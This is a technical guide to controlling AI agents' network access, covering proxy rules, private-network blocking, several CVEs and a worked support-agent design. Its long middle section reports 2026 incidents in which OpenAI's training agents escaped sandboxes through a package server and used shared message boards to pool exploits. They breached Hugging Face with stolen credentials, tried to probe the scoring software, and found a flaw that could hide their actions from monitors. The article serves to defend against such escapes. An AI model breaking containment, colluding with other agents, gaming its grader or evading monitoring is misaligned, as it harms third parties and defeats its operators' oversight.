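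Rules based on paths and methods address a different weakness, which is that allowing a whole host permits too much. In the version of Claude Code that runs in Anthropic's cloud, for example, the agent uses git, the standard tool for sharing code changes, through a special proxy. The agent has only a limited credential that works with this proxy. When the agent tries to upload changes, the proxy checks, for example, that they are going to the branch configured for the task. It then adds the real login token, which the agent cannot access, and passes the request to GitHub. The agent can therefore perform one kind of operation without having access to all of github.com, which an ordinary allowlist would have to permit.

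Some tools apply similar rules to general web traffic. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* can restrict an agent to particular URL paths, and simedw's proxy can allow an agent to read public code repositories while blocking writes to private ones. Applying such rules to HTTPS traffic normally requires decrypting it. Vaughan explains that Codex's read-only mode cannot check the HTTP method of a request inside an encrypted tunnel unless the proxy intercepts TLS.

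Finer rules also take more work, because someone has to learn how each service uses its paths and methods and update the rules when the service changes. Some services send every operation as a POST request to a single path, so the proxy has to parse the request body to tell reads from writes. A decrypting proxy also handles many secrets, which makes it an attractive target. With Claude Code's credential masking, commands see only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real secret on the way out. This protection is weaker if the operator doesn't specify which hosts should receive the secret, because the proxy then replaces the placeholder in requests to any host on the allowlist, including any broad entries.

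This work is easiest to justify for services where strangers have accounts and the agent needs permission to write, such as code hosts and file storage. For a package source that the agent only reads, a plain host entry is often enough. An agent that needs the open web is safer without secrets or access to internal services, because no practical list could cover the sites it will visit.

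## How does blocking private networks work, and where does it fail?

To keep an agent away from internal services, private-network blocking refuses connections to loopback, private, link-local and other non-public addresses. It allows all other connections, so it suits an agent that browses the open web, because the operator doesn't have to predict which sites the agent will visit. A domain allowlist suits an agent with a few known destinations, but that agent also needs private-network blocking because an allowed name can resolve to a private address.

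### The addresses to refuse

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official registries of special-purpose addresses. A registry entry gives the first address of a range and a prefix length, which is the number of leading bits that all addresses in the range share. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so 10.0.0.0/8 leaves 24 bits free and contains 2^24, or 16,777,216, addresses. These are the main ranges in IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), which IANA last updated in October 2025:

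| IPv4 range | Purpose | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 | Loopback | 16,777,216 |
| 10.0.0.0/8 | Private networks | 16,777,216 |
| 172.16.0.0/12 | Private networks | 1,048,576 |
| 192.168.0.0/16 | Private networks | 65,536 |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local, including the usual metadata address | 65,536 |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Shared space, mainly for internet providers' own networks | 4,194,304 |
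| 0.0.0.0/8 | "This network", which can mean the machine itself | 16,777,216 |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | Performance tests of network equipment | 131,072 |
| 240.0.0.0/4 | Reserved | 268,435,456 |

IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, so most of their ranges are far larger. IANA (2006) lists them in a separate registry:

| IPv6 range | Purpose | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ::1/128 | Loopback | 1 |
| ::/128 | Unspecified address | 1 |
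| fc00::/7 | Unique local, the counterpart of IPv4 private networks | 2^121 |
| fe80::/10 | Link-local | 2^118 |
| ::ffff:0:0/96 | IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form | 2^32 |
| 64:ff9b::/96 | Translation between IPv6 and IPv4 | 2^32 |
| 64:ff9b:1::/48 | Translation inside a local network | 2^80 |

Each address in the translation ranges contains an IPv4 address. IANA marks one of them, 64:ff9b::/96, as globally reachable, so a guard that relies on this mark would accept the whole range, including addresses that contain a private IPv4 address. The guard should also extract the IPv4 address and check it.

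The two registries also omit some addresses an operator should refuse, including multicast addresses (224.0.0.0/4 and ff00::/8), which are used to send one message to a group of machines, and fec0::/10, an abandoned range of private IPv6 addresses.

A short blocklist written from memory is likely to miss some address ranges. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* reports that the guard on OpenClaw's fetch tool missed several special-use IPv4 ranges in versions up to 2026.2.21-2. The advisory describes the impact as low because an attack also requires that OpenClaw's machine can reach something in one of those ranges.

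Even a complete list fails if an internal service has a public address. Cloudflare, for example, sells a service that connects company laptops to private applications by name. When a laptop looks up such a name, it receives a stand-in address that Cloudflare uses to route the connection. According to Cloudflare's *Hostname routing is now generally available, with a new public IP range* (2026), the default stand-ins used to come from the shared range 100.64.0.0/10 but now come from a block of 4,096 public addresses that Cloudflare owns. A guard built from IANA's registry would block the old range but not the new one, so an operator who runs an agent on such a laptop should add Cloudflare's range to the list.

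### From a name to a checked connection

A guard can easily recognise "localhost" or 192.168.0.1 in a URL. An ordinary name gives no such warning, because its owner can point it at any address. This can be innocent, since many companies give their internal services names under their public domain. It can also be an attack, in which a stranger points a harmless-looking name at a private address and gets the agent to open it. A guard therefore has to check the address that the name resolves to, using a procedure like this one:

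1. **Parse the URL once.** Refuse anything except http and https. Use the same parsed host and port for every later step.
2. **Resolve the name.** Collect all its IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and refuse the request if the lookup fails.
3. **Check every address.** Refuse the request if any of them falls in a forbidden range.
4. **Connect only to a checked address.** Do not look up the name again.
5. **Repeat for each redirect.** Stop the client from following redirects by itself, and send each new URL back to step 1.

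Suppose an agent requests https://news.example.com/today, and the DNS lookup returns 104.18.27.120 and 192.168.0.1. The first address is public and passes the check, but the second is in the private range 192.168.0.0/16, so the guard refuses the request and contacts neither address.

The guard could instead discard the private address and connect to the public one, which would also be safe if the connection really goes there. But many clients try a name's other addresses when one fails, so a small programming mistake could still send the request to the private address. Refusing the request avoids this risk and alerts the operator to a DNS record that is either wrong or malicious. However, it also blocks legitimate sites with badly configured records.

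Step 4 prevents DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a name returns a public address to the first lookup and a private one to the second. This can happen if a guard checks the name and then passes it to an ordinary fetch function, which looks it up again. The guard avoids the second lookup by connecting to the address it has already checked. The client still sends the original name in the Host header and checks the server's certificate against it, so encrypted sites work normally.

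ModPageSpeed's *Air-Gapped Headless Rendering* describes a working version of this procedure. ModPageSpeed is web server software with an optional feature that converts pages to plain text for AI crawlers, which requires loading untrusted pages. The software resolves each outside host, refuses the request if any address is private, and gives the checked address to the program that makes the connection. It also removes proxy settings from that program's environment, because a proxy would look up the name itself. This is the vendor's description of its own code, not an independent test.

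### The PraisonAI guard

PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a guard that skipped the lookup. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61780* (2026) records the flaw as CVE-2026-57126, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* (2026) gives the details, reproducing a report by the security researcher Kai Aizen.

PraisonAI's guard recognised private addresses written as numbers, in several notations, but it approved ordinary hostnames without resolving them. An attacker who could influence the URL could use a name with a fixed DNS record pointing to an internal service, with no need for DNS rebinding. PraisonAI would then return the service's response to the model. Aizen's published test shows the guard approving such names but does not fetch anything from an internal service.

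The developers had clearly meant to prevent this. Their list of forbidden hosts included the usual metadata address, and according to a comment in the code, the guard checked what a name resolved to. An earlier security fix had made the guard recognize more ways of writing a numerical address, but it didn't change how the guard handled names. PraisonAI's file tools already contained the right check, but the web tools didn't use it.

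The fix looks up the name and refuses the request if the lookup fails. Aizen's OSV record lists the fix in version 1.6.59 of the praisonaiagents package, but OSV's *CVE-2026-55526* (2026), which appears to describe the same flaw, lists it in 1.6.58.

PraisonAI's developers missed other steps of the procedure elsewhere:

- **A failed lookup:** OSV's *CVE-2026-55537* (2026) concerns webhooks, which are URLs that PraisonAI contacts about a job. PraisonAI accepted a webhook if the name lookup failed, then looked the name up again when it sent the message. By then the name could lead to an internal service.
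- **Redirects:** According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55523*, the `web_crawl` tool checked the URL it was given but followed redirects without checking them. INCIBE describes this as an incomplete fix for earlier flaws in the same tool.
- **A second lookup:** INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61430* (2026) reports that `web_crawl` checked a name and then resolved it again to connect, which allowed DNS rebinding. Version 1.6.78 fixed this.

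A developer can make such mistakes less likely by putting the whole procedure in one function that every tool has to use. The function also needs a test for each step, because PraisonAI's guard would have passed a test that tried only numerical addresses.

### OpenClaw's default policy

OpenClaw also refuses private, internal and special-use destinations by default. An operator can allow all of them with the `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` setting, or exempt particular host names such as localhost. A separate list of blocked names overrides every exception, and OpenClaw checks it before any lookup. This list also applies to redirects for the fetch tool.

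These defaults are sensible, and the setting's name warns the operator. But OpenClaw's guard has had flaws too. It missed some address ranges, and it could check one address but connect to another. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22181* (2026), this mismatch could happen on machines with the standard proxy variables set, because OpenClaw sent the checked request through the proxy, which could choose a different address. An attacker could then reach internal services that were accessible from the proxy, according to VulnCheck's *DNS Pinning Bypass via Environment Proxy Configuration in web_fetch*. Version 2026.3.2 fixes the mismatch.

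OpenClaw's *Network proxy* mentions an option for operators who want a proxy to look up hostnames for the fetch tool. The proxy then has to check the IP addresses, because OpenClaw can no longer determine which one the request will use.

### Application code, proxies and firewalls

| Where the check runs | Traffic covered | What it can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Requests made by one tool | The whole URL, every resolved address and each redirect | Requests made by other programs |
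| Proxy | Programs that have to use the proxy | The host name, the port and the address it connects to | Traffic that takes another route |
| Firewall | Everything that crosses it | The final address and port | Requests that a proxy makes on the agent's behalf |

A check in application code can give the agent a useful error message, and the developer can adapt it to each tool.

A proxy avoids much of the trouble with names whose addresses change, because the same program looks up the name and opens the connection. When the client follows a redirect, the new request also has to pass through the proxy. The proxy must still refuse private addresses, including its own. If a client asks it for localhost, the name refers to the proxy's machine, where an administration interface may be listening.

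A firewall checks the destination address of each packet, so changing DNS records or redirects can't disguise where a request is going. A firewall can only block traffic that passes through it, however. Loopback traffic never leaves the machine, so only a rule on the machine itself can block it. If the agent uses a proxy, the firewall can check only the connection to the proxy, not where the proxy sends the request.

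### Browsers and fetch tools

A guard on the fetch tool does not also protect the browser. A fetch tool makes one request at a time, using code the developer controls. A browser looks up names, follows redirects and loads whatever files a page refers to, and a script on the page can send more requests after the page has loaded. A tool that checks a URL before giving it to the browser checks only the first of these requests, and the browser will look up the name again.

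OpenClaw tries to close this gap by intercepting page loads while the agent is acting and shortly afterwards, then checking the final URL. Its documentation calls this "request-level interception, not a network firewall" and warns that redirects, some background requests and scripts that run later can escape it. The final check may show that the browser reached a forbidden page, but the request may already have done damage. OpenClaw says that complete prevention needs a proxy that enforces the policy, or network isolation outside the browser.

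ModPageSpeed is stricter. It switches off the browser's own network access and intercepts every request the page makes. A separate program makes the permitted requests using the procedure above, and ModPageSpeed passes the results back to the browser. If the browser doesn't accept the commands to switch off its network access, the session ends.

This works well for extracting text, because ModPageSpeed can refuse images, video and long-lived connections. It also limits requests to the site being loaded and to outside hosts that the operator has listed. A general browsing agent needs broader access, so its operator will usually have to rely on a proxy or firewall.

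### Exceptions for local servers and internal APIs

Blocking private networks stops a developer's agent from testing an online shop on localhost, and a company's support agent from looking up orders through an internal API. If operators can only allow this work by turning the blocking off, many will.

An exception to the block should be only as broad as the task requires. A developer testing a shop on port 3000 needs the agent to reach only that port on localhost. An exception for every port would also expose any administration interface on the machine. OpenClaw's documented exceptions list host names without ports, so an operator who exempts localhost should assume that the agent can reach every local service, and should use a firewall rule to limit the ports.

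For an internal API, the operator can specify the host name, the port and the address the name should resolve to. Specifying the address protects against changes to the DNS record, whether accidental or deliberate. ModPageSpeed has a partial version of this check. It allows a site's own server to have a private address, as it often does, but refuses the request if the name resolves to any link-local address, so a bad DNS record for the site can't direct requests to the metadata service.

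Sometimes the developer can avoid an exception by running the shop inside the agent's sandbox. If the sandbox has its own network environment, localhost refers to the sandbox, and the agent can test the shop without access to anything on the developer's laptop. This is more work if the shop depends on a database elsewhere, but a copy of the database filled with test data is safer for the agent to use.

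Authentication on the internal service limits the harm if an exception is too broad or the guard fails. A port probe can still find the service, but a request without a valid login can't read its data. OpenClaw requires a token or password on the interface that controls its browser, even though that interface listens only on loopback, and the interface ignores identity headers from proxies. Authentication helps less if the agent has the login, so the agent's account should have few permissions. For example, it could be allowed to read orders but not change them.

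Cloud machines need further precautions, because the AWS hop limit described earlier may stop an agent in a container from reaching the metadata address, but not one that runs directly on the machine. An operator can add a firewall rule that blocks the agent's account from that address, and avoid giving the machine a cloud role that the agent doesn't need.

### Chrome's local-network permission

Browsers have recently added their own check. MDN's *Local network access* describes a system that sorts addresses into public, local and loopback, and asks the user for permission when a public website makes a request to a local or loopback address. This is meant to stop a malicious page from using a visitor's browser to attack the router or printer at home. Chrome classifies a destination by the address it resolves to (Google, 2025), so a public name doesn't hide a private address.

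The table follows Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026).

| Chrome version | Change |
|---|---|
| 142 | Websites need permission for local-network requests |
| 145 | Local-network and loopback requests have separate permissions |
| 146 | Companies can reclassify address ranges as public or private |
| 147 | The restriction also covers WebSocket and WebTransport, two kinds of long-lived connection |
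| 152 | Google was due to remove a temporary opt-out for companies |

Version 152 became the stable release on 25 August 2026, according to Google's *Chrome 152* (2026). Microsoft extended the same opt-out in its Edge browser to at least version 152. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) records a medium-severity flaw that let a web page bypass the check. Google fixed the flaw in version 147.

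The permission helps protect an agent's browser when a hostile page's script tries to contact an internal service, but it doesn't control where the agent itself goes. According to *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), an announcement to Chrome's developers, Chrome does not enforce the restriction when the main page navigates to a new address. An agent that opens an internal URL in a tab therefore sees no prompt. In the discussion that followed, the Chromium engineer Hubert Chao said that Chrome was not yet enforcing the restriction on requests from local sites to loopback addresses, although MDN and Google's release notes include these requests in their definitions. He also said that Firefox was introducing its own version, starting with users who had its tracking protection on.

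The prompt also depends on a person being there to answer it. An automated browser may run with nobody watching, and some automation tools can grant permissions without asking anyone. An operator should decide in advance which sites may have the permission and deny it to the rest.

The change also disrupted ordinary development work. Chris_Lewis reported a problem on Shopify's developer forum in *Chrome 142 default flag breaks network requests*, and other developers then wrote that their shop extensions could no longer reach servers on localhost. One had switched to Firefox. Cloudflare moved its stand-in addresses to a public range because Chrome was blocking background requests to the old ones. Companies can avoid some of this by using browser policy to grant the permission to chosen sites. They can also use Chrome's policies to mark every address as public, but that turns the protection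 off completely.

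## What happens when an allowed service can reach further than the agent?

Domain allowlists and private-network blocking check where an agent's own requests go. They don't control what a permitted service does after it receives a request. Suppose an operator lets a coding agent contact only a package server, which stores software packages and downloads any it lacks from the internet. The permitted connections are:

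> agent → package server → internet

The agent can't connect to the internet directly. But if it can take control of the package server, or make the server send requests the agent chooses, it can use the server's connection. An agent's transitive reach is everything it can contact through the services it is allowed to contact.

The same allowlist entry can give an agent different reach, depending on what the agent can make the allowed service do. A server that downloads only named packages from two fixed sources adds very little. If a flaw lets the agent choose the URL, a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF), the agent can reach every host the server can contact. An agent with administrator rights on the server can also use its stored credentials and change its settings.

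In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a package server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The network OpenAI intended

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. An agent could have a command line, a browser and a package installer, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others needed packages or limited browsing.

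Two internal services met those needs. A web cache gave some workloads access to internet content under central controls. Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI, supplied software so that agents did not need to contact public package sources. The package server was allowed to use the internet only to download packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

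This design was sensible by ordinary standards because the agents could connect directly to only a few destinations, which OpenAI ran. But it relied on the package server doing nothing for an agent except delivering packages, and that assumption failed.

### From a failed request to internet access

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The sandbox blocked internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended it to be. The agent tried to make the package server fetch outside material for it. This server-side request forgery (SSRF) attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server in the process.

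Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file and left a note on the server asking others to upload the file. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the server, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to use it as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package server to get internet access, partly by using information from the message board. That day, other agents went through the web cache instead. They found six Hugging Face login tokens left exposed online, used them to write to the site, and set up a small web proxy there. Five minutes later, an agent sent a Google search through it. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but it is also a case of transitive reach, because the agents could contact the cache, the cache could contact Hugging Face, and Hugging Face would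 run a program that contacted other sites.

On 12 June an agent also made the package server send a request to its own loopback address, and the server returned its version number. On 26 June agents used a different flaw to gain administrator rights with the shared credential, and they were later able to run commands on the server.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to port scanning on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that another internal team had seen both the message board and forbidden internet access a month earlier. OpenAI had two warnings before July, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not understand the significance of the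 agents' messages.

### The July intrusion

Heavy agent activity brought the package server down late on 4 July. Responders took the server offline and rebuilt it after finding signs that someone had gained administrator access. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions involved in the June flaw, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send.

These repairs held for about two days. The new server came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. OpenAI attributes this escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in the package server.

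GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes the escape as one event in which agents combined an SSRF flaw with the administrator flaw. OpenAI's report, published two weeks later, places the administrator flaw in June. This matters to defenders because it means the July escape happened after OpenAI had blocked that flaw.

On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

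Between 11 and 13 July agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stole credentials for Hugging Face's private network and used them to connect an application that they had taken over on Modal, a cloud platform. By then the agents had put together a much longer chain:

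> sandbox → package server → internet → application on Modal → Hugging Face's private network → source code

OpenAI's sandbox controls governed only the first connection, from the agent to the allowed service. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

### The METR and Redwood analysis

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides a partial check on OpenAI's account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

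They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They also support OpenAI's description of the weakness in the package server. The server didn't keep its users' activity separate, and an agent could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. The attack therefore seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. If so, keeping the answer keys off Hugging Face might not have prevented it.

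Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training runs of May and June or verify OpenAI's report, so the first half of the sequence relies on OpenAI's account. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and describe those agents as often unreliable, so their counts are best read as estimates.

### What the network controls blocked

| Date | What agents tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
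| 8 May | Opening Google Drive files directly | Blocked |
| 8 May | Making the package server fetch outside material | Failed |
| 26 May | The same, using a flaw | Reached the internet |
| 26 May | Writing to Hugging Face through the web cache | Succeeded |
| 6 July | Reaching outside addresses through the rebuilt server | Failed three times |
| 8 July | The same | Reached the internet |
| 9 July | Connecting directly after taking over the virtual machine | Blocked |
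| May to July | Exchanging messages through the package server | Succeeded |

The block on direct connections held in both cases, even against an agent that controlled the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI presumably enforced it somewhere the agent couldn't edit. The successful requests all went through services that could themselves contact the internet.

The messages between agents never had to leave OpenAI's network, so cutting the package server's internet connection would not have stopped them. The messages also made each flaw an agent discovered more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If, for illustration, one agent in 10,000 would find a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents working independently finds it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. Proper isolation would limit use of the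 flaw to the agents that found it, whereas a message board lets one agent share it with all the others.

### Shared credentials and impossible tasks

The shared credential caused most of its harm in May and June, when it gave agents write access and a starting point for gaining administrator rights. Removing it did not prevent the July incident, in which agents rebuilt the message board using requests that required no login. Giving each workload its own credentials therefore helps only if the server also refuses anonymous requests and limits what each credential permits.

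Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. The July test, ExploitGym, asks a model to develop a working attack on software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore over 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that couldn't be done as specified.

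In May the network restriction made some tasks impossible. An operator who takes an agent offline should check that the work can be done offline and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop in such cases. This should reduce escape attempts, but it doesn't limit how far a successful one could go.

### The September incident

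On 20 September a model in training reached the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to have no access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, it sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. It took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand, or 2.5 hours according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

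OpenAI paused training with tool use for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. It had already paused some work with frontier models after the July incident, including runs in which the models could execute code. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made since then had not been enough.

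OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The news accounts don't report whether an allowed service relayed the queries, so this incident is weaker evidence than the one in July that an agent can extend its reach through such a service. It does show that a mistake in a sandbox's settings can break its isolation, without the agent finding a new software flaw.

### OpenAI's network changes and later tests

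On 20 July OpenAI reduced outbound traffic from its research containers, at first by denying workloads there all outbound access. It also deleted private links to the web cache and later removed the package server from that environment. Its longer-term plan prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, though they may use a cached internet service if a specific task requires it. Other workloads can get live pages only case by case. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster restrict network access, and OpenAI is adding measures to stop a compromised service from opening new routes.

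OpenAI went further after the September incident. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across boundaries that should have separated them. OpenAI fixed what they found. It also said that the tests had not revealed a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors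 would detect.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new release followed at the time. An operator who promptly installed every release would still have had the flaw.

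On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

The total number of incidents is disputed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. California sued the company on 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (International Business Times UK) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

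### Limiting what an allowed service adds

GitLab's broadest recommendation is to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach like an internet-facing server, patching and restricting it just as carefully. GitLab also advises operators to block functions that clients never use, limit what the package server can contact, and monitor its traffic. That traffic varies little, so bulk uploads or repeated requests for missing packages should stand out. The OpenAI incidents also support giving each workload its own credentials and adding a second network barrier.

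| Remedy | What it could have prevented | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the server's own egress | Requests to arbitrary websites | Permitted sources where strangers can publish files |
| Close unused functions | The June route to administrator rights | Flaws in functions that clients need |
| Separate, read-only credentials | Notes written with the shared login | Anonymous access and flaws that bypass the login |
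| Add an independent network barrier | Outbound traffic from a compromised server | Mistakes or stolen credentials that affect both barriers |

If OpenAI's package server had been able to contact only package sources, an agent could not have used it to open the public bug-tracking page it reached on 8 July. Blocking Hugging Face is harder, because an AI company may well want its package server to download models from there. The agents also stored files in an account on another public platform and got the package server to fetch them. An operator can avoid both problems by copying approved packages onto a server that has no internet connection, but agents then have to wait whenever they need a package that nobody has approved yet.

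A client that installs packages does not need the server's administration, configuration or token-renewal functions. A filter in front of the server can refuse calls to those functions before the server's own code handles them. This reduces the number of flaws an agent can try, but it does not make the remaining functions safe. OpenAI had restricted some requests before the July escape, and the agents found another way.

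Giving each run a separate credential that expires with the run and permits only downloads lets responders see what each agent did and cut off one agent without affecting the others. The server's cache has to be separate too, or agents may still be able to exchange messages through it.

A second barrier has to check the package server's outgoing connections, and the server must not be able to change it. A second filter that applied the same allowlist to the agent would approve the agent's connection to the server, just as the first did. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to other machines. This may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A firewall that those credentials could change would not have been an independent barrier.

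### Did the allowlist fail?

GitLab thinks operators focus too narrowly on the agent when they write allowlists, considering what data could leave through each entry but not what the service behind it can contact. The July evidence mostly supports this. The block on direct connections worked and left the agents with very few services to attack, but OpenAI mistakenly treated the agents' permitted connections as the limit of what they could reach.

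Extending the list to cover the package server's own connections would probably have stopped the internet access through that server on 26 May, but not the separate route through the web cache. Whether it would have stopped the July intrusion is less clear, because by then the agents were finding one unknown flaw after another, and a realistic list might have included Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's later tests give this view some support, since its agents still found ways out of the strengthened environments.

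Most operators face a smaller risk because OpenAI was testing models for their hacking ability, with reduced safeguards and far more computing effort than its customers can use. In preliminary experiments designed after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A persistent attacker could still steer an ordinary agent by prompt injection.

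As GitLab observes, any system that runs code behind an egress list has the same structure, including the machines many companies use to build and test software. An agent can also exploit a flaw that is already public, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July when they used one in Linux to take over a machine. For a company with an ordinary coding agent, patching the package server and limiting its egress are probably the best places to start. A fully offline package server is easier to justify for a laboratory that tests models' ability to break into computers.

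## How should the controls be combined?

Each control described so far leaves gaps, so an operator needs several that fail in different ways. Suppose a software company runs a support agent on a cloud machine. A customer describes a problem and may attach a log file. The agent looks for an answer in the company's public documentation, sometimes runs a short script to analyse the log, and creates a ticket through an internal API if staff need to take over. The scripts need a few software packages, which the agent installs from the company's own package server before it reads the customer's message.

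The agent's commands run in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to a proxy on another machine. The program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, so the policy needs no entry for the model provider. The proxy intercepts TLS, which lets it check methods and paths, and enforces this policy:

| Destination | Method | Path | Credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs.example.com, port 443 | GET | /guides/ and below, with no query string | None | Look up answers |
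| packages.example.internal, port 443 | GET | /approved/ and below, during setup only | Download-only token for this conversation, added by the proxy | Install packages |
| tickets.example.internal, port 443 | POST | /v1/tickets | Token that can only create support tickets, added by the proxy | Pass a problem to staff |
| Anything else | Any | Any | None | Refuse and log |

The two internal hosts have private addresses, so the proxy allows each one only on a single port and at its expected address, and refuses all other non-public addresses. It has to check the address even for hosts on the list. Docker's experimental sandboxes skipped this check for hosts that the operator had explicitly allowed, to improve performance. If the DNS record for an allowed name had changed to point to an internal service, the agent could have reached that service.

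### Four requests

To file a permitted ticket, the agent calls a ticket tool with a summary and a description. The tool builds the POST request and sends it to the proxy, which checks the host, port, method and path, then confirms that the hostname resolves to the expected address. The proxy removes any login header the agent supplied, adds the real token and forwards the request. The API returns a ticket number, which the agent gives to the customer.

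Suppose a customer's log file contains injected text telling the agent to fetch the cloud machine's settings from the metadata service. The ticket tool has no URL field, so the agent tries a command instead. If the command uses the proxy, the proxy refuses the request because no entry matches it. If the command connects directly, the firewall drops the connection. Even if both barriers failed, the metadata service would have no role credentials to return, because the operator has given the machine no cloud role.

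The log is too large to include in a ticket, so the agent decides, with no attacker involved, to upload it to a file-sharing site. The proxy refuses the unknown host before looking up its name, so not even the lookup leaves the company. The agent receives an error message with instructions to ask staff to collect the file, which gives it an acceptable way to finish.

**An attempt to change the proxy.** Later, a script needs a package that the agent didn't install during setup. The package route is now closed, so the agent changes the proxy setting in its own shell and tries to reach a public package site. The agent can change this setting, but the firewall blocks the new connection because it allows traffic only to the company's proxy. The attempt never reaches that proxy, so the operator can find it only in the firewall's log.

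### Tools that accept less

The documentation tool takes the name of a guide, and the ticket tool takes text. Neither takes a URL or a header. The application fills in the customer's account number from the login session, so injected text can't make the ticket tool file a ticket under someone else's account.

Narrow tools reduce the number of bad requests that reach the proxy, but they don't restrict a command line. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor any program that the call then starts. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits on every process in the sandbox. If the support agent didn't need scripts, the operator could remove the command line and avoid much of this work.

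### Credentials that the agent never holds

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests. The operator writes a short program called an outbound Worker, which runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. When code in the sandbox contacts a host the operator has chosen, Cloudflare passes the request to this program. The program can log, change or refuse the request, or add a header containing a secret and forward it. The agent receives the response without having the secret.

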